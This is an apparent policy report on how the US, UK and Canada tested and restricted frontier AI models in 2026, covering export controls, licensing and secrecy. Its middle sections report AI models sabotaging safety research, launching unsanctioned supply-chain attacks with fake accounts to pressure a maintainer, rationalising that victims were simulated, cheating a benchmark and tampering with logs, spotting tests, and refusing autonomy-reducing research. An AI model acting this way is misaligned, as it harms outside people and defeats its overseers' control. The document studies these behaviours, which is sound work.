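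OpenAI complied the next day. Around 20 companies got the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving customers individually. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test new models' security before a wider release. The restriction therefore came before at least some of the testing meant to inform it. No announcement or press account of the request indicates that GPT-5.6 had failed a test.

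OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's case. But Altman wrote on social media that the company had planned an open launch, and he called the change "bad news". In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

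### Whether this amounts to licensing

The argument over licensing began before either episode. Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft in May after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, phoned him with objections. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried voluntary review could become de facto licensing. In the Lawfare essay *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought this fear was overblown. They considered the draft about as modest as a federal intervention could be and noted that it expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but they accepted that a voluntary programme could become the template for a compulsory one.

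They worried more that the government would have no settled procedure at all. Without one, they wrote, a serious cyber threat would leave the White House to improvise under pressure, and it would probably overreach. The events of June fit that prediction fairly well. Trump had signed a version of the order by then, but its procedures weren't ready.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides which standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He says this amounts to a licensing system, though no single step created it. The paper's publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI must have taken note. He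 accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the controls on Anthropic may even have been legitimate, but he objects to secret rules because they would allow a president to favour friends and punish enemies.

The order itself disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kessler described it as the current framework, and OpenAI called its own conduct "voluntary". But Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the order's pathway. If a company risks export controls by declining, the scheme isn't voluntary in the ordinary sense.

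Also, the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3 of the order. The Commerce Department acted under export-control powers it already had, so the order and the letter of 12 June can both be valid, even though the letter required a licence. That licence was for foreign access rather than release, but for a product with customers all over the world, requiring it had much the same effect as requiring a licence for release.

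"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to these models in June and July. It is less clear that the term describes a lasting system, since a licensing system would normally have a published standard and some way to appeal. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but that the June action did not follow such a process.

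### Whether test findings drove the decisions

No American official publicly cited a government test to justify the restrictions. The closest thing to a stated finding came from Amazon, a private company, in the Fable case, and was a general reference to security in the GPT-5.6 case. Neither the Commerce Department's export bureau nor the two White House offices is a testing body, and there is no public sign that the NSA had designated any of these models under the new order.

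By 9 June it was public that British government testers had got past Fable 5's filters within hours, which looks at least as serious as Amazon's finding. It was also public that Mythos 5 was several times more likely than earlier models to continue sabotaging safety research. Commerce acted three days later, and as far as outsiders know, its concern was a jailbreak for cyber tasks. No American official seems to have responded publicly to the sabotage result.

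This is some evidence that officials acted on fears about cyberattacks and that testers' broader findings made little difference. It isn't conclusive, because officials could have read the British summary and decided not to mention it, or they could have had a classified assessment from the US Center. Kessler said that the government makes its own independent assessments of risk, which could be true with or without a classified assessment from the Center.

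The US Center and the export bureau belong to the same department, and Lutnick oversees both. If sharing a department ensured that testers were heard, it should have done so here. But in July Kessler mentioned only the Center's place in the department, although he could have quoted its findings with little risk to secrecy if they supported his case.

A tester with no power to compel anyone is in a stronger position when an office in the same department can take a product off the market, and the Center may still have gained from this. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a significant amount of computing power. The company presented this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and it might have offered some of it anyway.

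The UK Institute had no such neighbour, and its access to models depended partly on Washington. It could test Mythos 5 even while that model was restricted to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In September, during the interruption that followed the White House's request, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute's pre-release testing. Responsibility for the Institute was by then moving to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, but this didn't protect its access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, which suggests that access also depended on the developer's choice.

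The agencies didn't all get quite the same model, either. British testers had early versions of Mythos 5, the final filters for Fable 5 and, for the behaviour tests, technical data that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. It isn't publicly known which versions the Americans had. An agency with only the filtered public model couldn't have run the sabotage test in the same way, whatever its parent department wanted.

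The British government restricted nothing after its testers found a way past the filters, but this is also weak evidence, because the Institute can't stop a release, whichever department it belongs to. All the American decisions came from one administration within a month, when Mythos had made cyberattacks the obvious thing to fear, so they don't show how the same agencies would respond to a frightening result in biology or a model that resisted correction.

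Above all, these cases came too early to test the voluntary framework that gives the NSA its role. Officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, and according to the Center for American Progress, the administration didn't finish the framework until early August.

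## Whether misalignment and loss of control get tested

In a misuse test, the tester poses as a criminal and scores the help the model gives. To test for misalignment, testers give the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to do something it shouldn't, and watch what it does. In the British tests of June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 continued sabotaging a safety project without being asked to.

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A tester therefore has to work out what the limits were and whether the model could have known them, which is much harder than checking whether attack code runs.

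Testing for misalignment also takes longer, because an agent may work properly for hours and break a rule only once the job becomes difficult. Testers therefore need many long runs, and they have little time between models. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days so far in 2026. Testers also want the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because a model can take the same action by misreading its instructions or by knowingly breaking them. The public usually gets at most a summary of that reasoning, so testers depend on the developer's goodwill to see the rest.

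Models sometimes notice they are being tested, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and so look worse than it is. If it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual.

### British sabotage tests

The UK Institute was already running tests of this kind before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an early version of that model and three other models acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. Another AI simulated the rest of the setting, including the human colleagues and the computer's replies. The tasks involved changing or monitoring an AI model, in some scenarios the same model that was playing the assistant, and each task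 gave the assistant an opportunity to do the work badly on purpose. The Institute chose this setting because AI companies already use models for research, so a model that sabotaged the work could weaken the safeguards of later systems.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

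This is only partly reassuring. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. To make this less likely, the researchers had copied the tools of a real coding product and compared their simulations with records of the Institute's own staff at work. On ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the sabotage scenarios still stood out from real work, perhaps because companies rarely give models such sensitive jobs. The Institute also lacked GPT-5's full chain of thought, though it had those of the three Anthropic models.

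The same kind of test later produced the 14% result for Mythos 5, but only when the record showed sabotage already under way, so a tester who never started from such a record would have missed it.

### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the Institute found a much more serious case of misalignment while it was testing something else. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

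In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The Institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

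The set-up partly explains the agents' misbehaviour. The Institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both of which were common practice. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

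Security staff noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it started, when their monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. The scores from the exercise probably wouldn't have alerted them, because an agent that reached its target through a stranger's software might have counted as successful.

Other hacking exercises have exposed similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, so it widened the search to about 481 million. The UK Institute reviewed about 40,000 of its own transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A cyber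 agency with a few years of test records may therefore already hold some evidence of misalignment, which it could find by checking the transcripts for how models behaved as well as for their results.

An intelligence agency might have avoided the British accident, because it would probably have run the exercise on machines with no outside connection, where Mythos 5 couldn't have reached the maintainer. But then nobody would have learned that the model would try, unless the agency had also built a convincing imitation of the internet. The Institute seems right to be tightening its network controls now, but it will learn less by accident as a result and will have more need of tests designed to look for such behaviour.

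### Replaying the attack

The Institute's alignment researchers did not publish an explanation until late October. Agents on long jobs run out of room for their own records, so the software around them periodically replaces earlier work with a summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes restarting Mythos 5 from such a summary, at a point just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary to add facts suggesting, or stating outright, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated responses from the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

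After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, yet with 16 edits it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the exact question.

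Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer wasn't real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was to finish the task, though they say their evidence for this is indirect because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

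A capability test would have missed most of this. A questionnaire about the model's values would have missed it too, because Mythos 5 could correctly label the attack as wrong. The researchers needed the full chain of thought, the original transcripts and Anthropic's cooperation. They had all three because the incident happened on the Institute's own machines and Anthropic was willing to help.

### One hundred invented exercises

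To find out whether what happened in July was a one-off, the Institute wrote 100 fictional hacking challenges. In each one, earlier attempts have failed, the internet appears to be accessible, and the instructions say which machines the model may attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the Institute tested GPT-6 Astra first, before the model's release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each scenario five times and found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

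In the ten scenarios that had gone worst, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Astra also requested permission at least once in 82% of its runs on those scenarios. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. This may matter to company staff who leave agents running overnight, whatever they think about loss of control in general.

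By October the Institute had tested eight models in the exercises. The table, from Järviniemi and colleagues' results, shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
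| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero offers limited reassurance. The model mostly held back because an attack seemed impractical, and it often went ahead in the replay of the July incident, which began with an attack well advanced. A more capable model with the same tendencies would presumably face fewer obstacles.

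The newer Claude models look much better, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The Institute's researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from spotting the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about this. A company that sells the newer models has an interest in crediting better alignment, which is a good reason for somebody else to run the test as well.

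Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Some of its reasons for suspicion were wrong. It once concluded that a 64-character string was fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

### The American response to the Hugging Face break-in

The larger incident that July was the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, though each was supposed to be working alone. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that effort.

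Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and conducted the investigation with two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). None of them worked for a government. The Decoder reported that METR had already called on companies to log such incidents and have the worst investigated for underlying "motives", ideally by independent researchers.

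In Washington, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, and a Republican colleague proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to an article posted by Lieu's office. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill describes as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. That is closer to what most researchers call misalignment. The department would handle the emergency, but someone else would still have to find out beforehand which models were likely to cause one.

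The US Center's closest work to misalignment and loss of control is its research on cheating in evaluations and the October guidance on training incidents that it wrote with the NSA and CISA. An alignment researcher would also ask what else a cheating agent might do to achieve its goal, but the Center hasn't published a test that gives an American model the chance to misbehave and reports how often it does.

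The NSA's formal task is narrower. A benchmark of cyber capability will give Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 similar scores if they are about equally good at hacking, even though one attacked outsiders in 60% of the British scenarios and the other in 0.3%. If testers spend all 30 days of early access measuring skill, they will miss a difference that large.

The agency may know more about misbehaviour in the models it uses itself. NSPM-11 called for standard testing methods, due around early October. These could be very relevant to commercial models, but the agencies may never publish them.

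The Super Intelligence Force's report, due by early February 2027, could lead civilian testers to check whether models stay under control as well. As published accounts describe them, the task force's instructions don't explicitly call for misalignment tests, but they do require the report to cover how the government handles security breaches. After July, it can hardly do that without discussing agents that break in on their own initiative. It may still not recommend that a government body look for such behaviour before models are released.

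The difference between Britain and the US may have causes other than where their testers are housed. The British accident happened on the UK Institute's own machines, so its staff held every transcript, whereas OpenAI held the records of the American one. The UK Institute also has several times the budget. These factors don't fully explain the difference, because the British sabotage tests began months before either incident, and the US Center had published nothing similar by then. The UK Institute's founding paper had called for work on loss of control, which seems a more likely reason for the tests than the July events.

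### Canada without early access

The Canadian Institute helps fund research on alignment and autonomous agents, but there is no public record of it testing what any particular model does without being asked.

Canada could begin fairly cheaply. Petri, the tool that the British researchers adapted for their simulations, is open source, and they included GPT-5 in the sabotage study without its full chain of thought. A small team in Ottawa or Montreal could run similar scenarios on models already on sale, though the findings would come after release and the team would have less insight into why a model acted as it did. An innovation department that wants the public to trust AI has no obvious reason to object. The small budget and the Canadian Institute's habit of funding academics are more plausible obstacles.

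### Insiders, sabotage and hidden backdoors

Many people who worry about misalignment don't want a security agency in charge of testing. They expect it to test what enemies and criminals could do with a model and leave tests of the model's own behavior to someone else, and the NSA's benchmark fits that expectation.

There is also a respectable argument for leaving misalignment out of testing, and it may be good enough for an agency's own computers. The UK Institute itself says that containment has to work whether or not a model behaves as expected. A security officer could reasonably conclude that, if containment holds, it doesn't much matter why a model tries to get past it. This argument is of little help to a company that connects the same model to the internet and lets it handle email.

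Security agencies, however, have a lot of experience with trusted people who turn out to be untrustworthy. They limit what each employee can reach, keep logs, and require a second person to approve sensitive changes. They also search foreign equipment for hidden functions, as Lutnick asked the US Center to do with foreign models. Most of the British incident report would be familiar to a counter-intelligence officer, since it describes an insider who used legitimate access for an unapproved purpose and deceived strangers along the way. The British sabotage study is also an insider scenario, with an AI as the research assistant who can't be trusted.

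People in security have begun to discuss the subject in their own vocabulary. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the July attacks "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways nobody wanted. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) is subtitled "Indications & Warning", a term intelligence analysts use for the early signs of an attack. Its three authors wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and one of them is a cybersecurity professional.

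The comparison with human insiders has limits. Investigators usually look for a motive such as money or a grievance, but Mythos 5 seems to have acted only to finish the exercise, so they might well have cleared it. A single model can also work for thousands of organisations at once, while a disloyal employee betrays one employer at a time. But a security agency that took up this work would have a better method than it is used to, because it could rerun a model's decision with the facts changed, as the British researchers did, which is impossible with an employee's.

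The UK Institute has had "Security" in its name since February 2025 and has published more on misalignment since then than before. This is good evidence against the idea that a security label stops work on misalignment, but much weaker evidence about what happens in a security agency. Throughout that period the Institute was a research body, and for most of it the Institute was inside a science ministry. Its founding paper named loss of control, and it had staff who had joined to work on that problem. The alignment work continued under Adam Beaumont, the director from GCHQ, but he didn't bring GCHQ's recruitment rules or its intelligence customers with him, and those are the parts of an intelligence agency most likely to change what testers look for.

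## Who gets to see the results

If an intelligence agency did rerun a model's decisions to find out why it misbehaved, few people outside the agency might learn the answer. Governments withhold test results for at least three reasons. A state can classify a result, so that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Testers may have to keep results confidential because a developer lent them an unreleased product. Officials can also hold back drafts and advice so that they can disagree candidly before making a decision.

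Who can lift the secrecy depends on the reason for it. A government can declassify a finding when it likes. Commercial confidentiality is mostly up to the developer to waive, as Anthropic in effect did when it printed the UK Institute's summaries in its June system card. Protection for internal deliberation is the weakest of these grounds once officials have made a decision. In the US, it comes from Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The White House science office cited it in a letter releasing 83 pages of AI records only in part (OSTP, 2021). But American courts have long refused to let agencies use this exemption to hide "working law", meaning the rules they actually apply, so it protects a draft testing framework better than a finished one.

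### How a test result becomes classified

In the US, only officials authorized by the president, directly or through a superior, can classify new information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the government must own, produce or control the information, and it must fall into a listed category. The official must also be able to describe the damage that releasing it would do to national security. The severity of that damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, the highest level. One category is the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security, which would cover many results of a cyber test. Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can rarely check whether they have done so.

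Most documents are classified under an existing guide, without a new decision. An agency lists in the guide which facts are secret, and anyone who later records one of those facts has to mark the document accordingly. If the NSA's guide for its cyber benchmark lists models' scores as Secret, every new score, even a very low one, is secret as soon as someone writes it down.

Britain has no equivalent list of authorised officials. Under a Cabinet Office policy, whoever creates a document marks it Official, Secret or Top Secret, and most government work is Official. Canada labels a document Protected when a leak could hurt a person or a company, and Confidential, Secret or Top Secret when it could hurt the national interest.

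A tester's institutional home matters more under the laws on access to records than under the classification rules. A 1959 statute lets the NSA refuse to disclose anything about its activities, classified or not, but NIST has no such privilege. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the UK Institute through its parent department, which usually has to weigh the public interest before refusing a request on security or commercial grounds. The act does not cover GCHQ. The difference is smaller in Canada, where the Access to Information Act applies to both the Communications Security Establishment and the innovation department. Both must refuse to release anything another government supplied in confidence, unless that government agrees.

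### One invented finding, four testers

Suppose testers give an unreleased American model a copy of a mail server that thousands of hospitals use. Without any help, the model finds an unknown flaw and takes over the server in three of ten attempts.

A tester at the US Center would report a finding to the developer, which supplied the model partly to get such feedback. Other agencies would hear through the TRAINS Taskforce, and so would the British if they were testing the same model. The tester would probably lack the authority to classify the finding. Obama's order tells employees in that position to protect the information and send it to an agency that has the authority, which then has 30 days to decide, as long as the whole early-access period under Trump's order. Congress would probably have to ask. Outside researchers and the public would hear nothing until the model's release, and since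 June 2026 they might hear nothing afterward either.

The UK Institute would also tell the developer, probably with suggested fixes. It would tell the National Cyber Security Centre, because British hospitals may run the same server, and would very likely tell its American counterparts. A select committee could question the Institute in public about the result but not about the details of the flaw. After the release, the Institute would probably publish the score of three in ten and a general description of the test, as it did for Mythos Preview in April. Other researchers could then build a similar test, but they wouldn't get the attack itself.

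If the NSA tests a model, the developer might not learn the results. Under the executive order (Federal Register, 2026), agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Allied signals agencies might receive the results through existing intelligence channels. Legislators would learn more than they would from the Center, because American law requires intelligence agencies to keep two committees of Congress "fully and currently informed". The public might see an advisory telling hospitals to update their mail servers, with no mention of AI. The government might not issue even that if it preferred to keep the software flaw for its own use.

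The Canadian Institute probably wouldn't have the model. It might learn of the finding from the British through the planned Five Eyes channels, but Canadian law would then stop it from releasing it without British consent. If the Institute's own staff found the flaw after the model went on sale, they would have no developer's secrets to protect. They could warn the company and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, then publish a score once the server's maker had fixed the flaw.

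| Tester | Developer | Allied governments | Legislators | Outside researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center | Yes | Britain, in joint tests | If they ask | Unlikely since June 2026 | Unlikely since June 2026 |
| UK Institute | Yes, with fixes | Probably the US | In outline | Score and general method, after release | Score, after release |
| NSA | "As appropriate" | Perhaps the Five Eyes | Intelligence committees | Only if the agency sees fit | At most a warning |
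| Canadian Institute, told by Britain | Already knows | Already know | Cleared members at most | Only with British consent | Only with British consent |
| Canadian Institute, own test after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

These entries are guesses based on the law and on what each body did in 2026. Two real cases come close to the invented one. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). The law on informing Congress had worked, and Warner then made the result public. But outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing how many systems the NSA tried, or whether the model started with access to the network.

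The second case concerns encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and the US Center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break it. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. All this stayed private from the summer until December, when the NSA warned the public to upgrade and two of the companies issued a joint statement. The discoveries belonged to the companies, so the government probably couldn't have classified them under the 2009 order and needed the companies' cooperation. A civilian standards institute also knew about the discoveries and kept quiet, as the NSA did.

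### The framework that only companies have read

The executive order required a classified benchmark but didn't require secrecy for the voluntary framework under which developers hand over models. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. Asked why, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft by then (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in Washington to go through the text (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling".

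Some of the contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. That is potentially much broader than the order's test of cyber skill. "National security risks" could include help with a pathogen or an agent that escapes its operators, or officials may have meant only hacking. According to the leak, the government would also protect developers' secrets by keeping models in high-security environments, limiting which employees could use them, and logging who did.

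Allied governments also don't know whether they could be among the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and Axios couldn't find out. They had reason to wonder, because in June the export controls on Anthropic's models had cut off government agencies, banks and large companies in allied countries without warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

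Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August from the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. It also asked for the list of participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. When no documents came, it sued on 1 September. The four defendants didn't include the NSA, whose 1959 statute would have made a suit harder to win.

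Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer had been included in the discussion. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that by early November the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents.

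On 3 August five Democratic senators also wrote to ask the administration for its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)). The coalition letter of 9 September, which ARI (2026) published, had 28 signatories, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but they were also concerned about competition, because smaller laboratories can't prepare for the rules if only the largest companies know them.

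None of the usual grounds for secrecy clearly covers the whole framework. The White House says it isn't classified. Some terms may be commercially sensitive, but the administration has shown the text to competing companies in the same meetings. The framework is also finished, so officials have a weak case for withholding it as deliberative unless they can persuade a court that a voluntary framework isn't "working law."

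### What the NSA has said in public

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He wouldn't name the companies involved or confirm that any developer had handed over an unreleased system. DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. In most of these arrangements the NSA would be a customer, and would have a customer's reasons not to disclose which models it uses or how well they work.

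The NSA does publish advice, but a company could act on it without learning anything about the tests behind it. The agency's news page on frontier models carries a June joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies and a September warning that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale.

VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but gives no names or reasons. He thinks the overall approach is smart. If he is right, the record of American interventions in June and July covers only the ones that became public.

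### The halt at the US Center

The public began to see less of the US Center's work before the NSA's scheme was running. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much the public would see.

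The first published objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the Center be allowed to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

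Despite the halt, the Center published reports in July on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second with the British. NIST described Kimi K3's failures in detail. In tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the model never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws, but the written results don't name those models or give their individual scores.

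On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the Center had been blocked from publishing assessments. Khanna (2026) also asked about the Center no longer reporting how far Chinese models repeat party propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the Center was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Propaganda scores wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack, so security is a poor explanation for leaving them out. The Center may have been short of staff, or its superiors may have cared only about hacking by then.

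It's hard to say how much the pause changed, because the Center hadn't published an evaluation of an individual American model since 2024. Officials may have stopped reports that were nearly ready, or ruled out ones that developers wouldn't have agreed to anyway. But a pause tied to implementing the order should have ended in August, when the administration finished the framework. In November, ABC News still described publication as stopped, although the Center had put out guidance for developers in October.

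### What Britain and Canada publish and withhold

The UK AI Security Institute publishes hacking scores for named models, including American ones, and has published a detailed account of its July accident. It withholds the tasks themselves, the exact wording of jailbreaks, most of its work on biology and, usually, results on unreleased models. Ordinary results can also stay internal for a long time, such as those from its 2025 hacking tests on models that anyone could download.

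Canada publishes results from joint tests and has much less to withhold. In its July blog post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for sharing clear information about evaluations because it helps people make informed decisions. The institute can follow this principle easily because it has no confirmed access to unreleased models, and it hasn't had to choose in public between its own advice and a developer's nondisclosure agreement.

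### Arguments for and against secrecy

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* acknowledges that classifying the cyber benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification also makes the test harder for developers to game. A company that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, or just badly enough to stay below the threshold for a covered frontier model. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker reason to hide which subjects the test covers.

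De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that export controls on encryption are a precedent for this division. The government published the key length that triggered a review, so a company could tell in advance whether its product was covered, but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because a model's hacking skill, unlike the length of a key, can't be read from its specifications. A public limit on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, but De Mooy concedes that developers could stay under it or add dangerous abilities afterwards with very little computing.

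Secrecy can also make the tests better. Testers with clearances can recreate real attacks on real networks, which they couldn't do if they had to publish the scenario. Developers may also share more. Competing companies told the government about their progress on encryption, and they probably would have hesitated if the US Center had planned to issue a press release.

However, mistakes last longer when few people can look for them. Anthropic could challenge the government's concern about Fable 5 in June because it had learned roughly what the jailbreak was. A developer can't challenge an NSA assessment it hasn't been told about. Colleagues with security clearances can check the work, but they often share the same training and superiors. The Pentagon has had this problem with weapons testing. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*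 (2026), Congress put a separate testing office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how the Bradley armoured vehicle performed.

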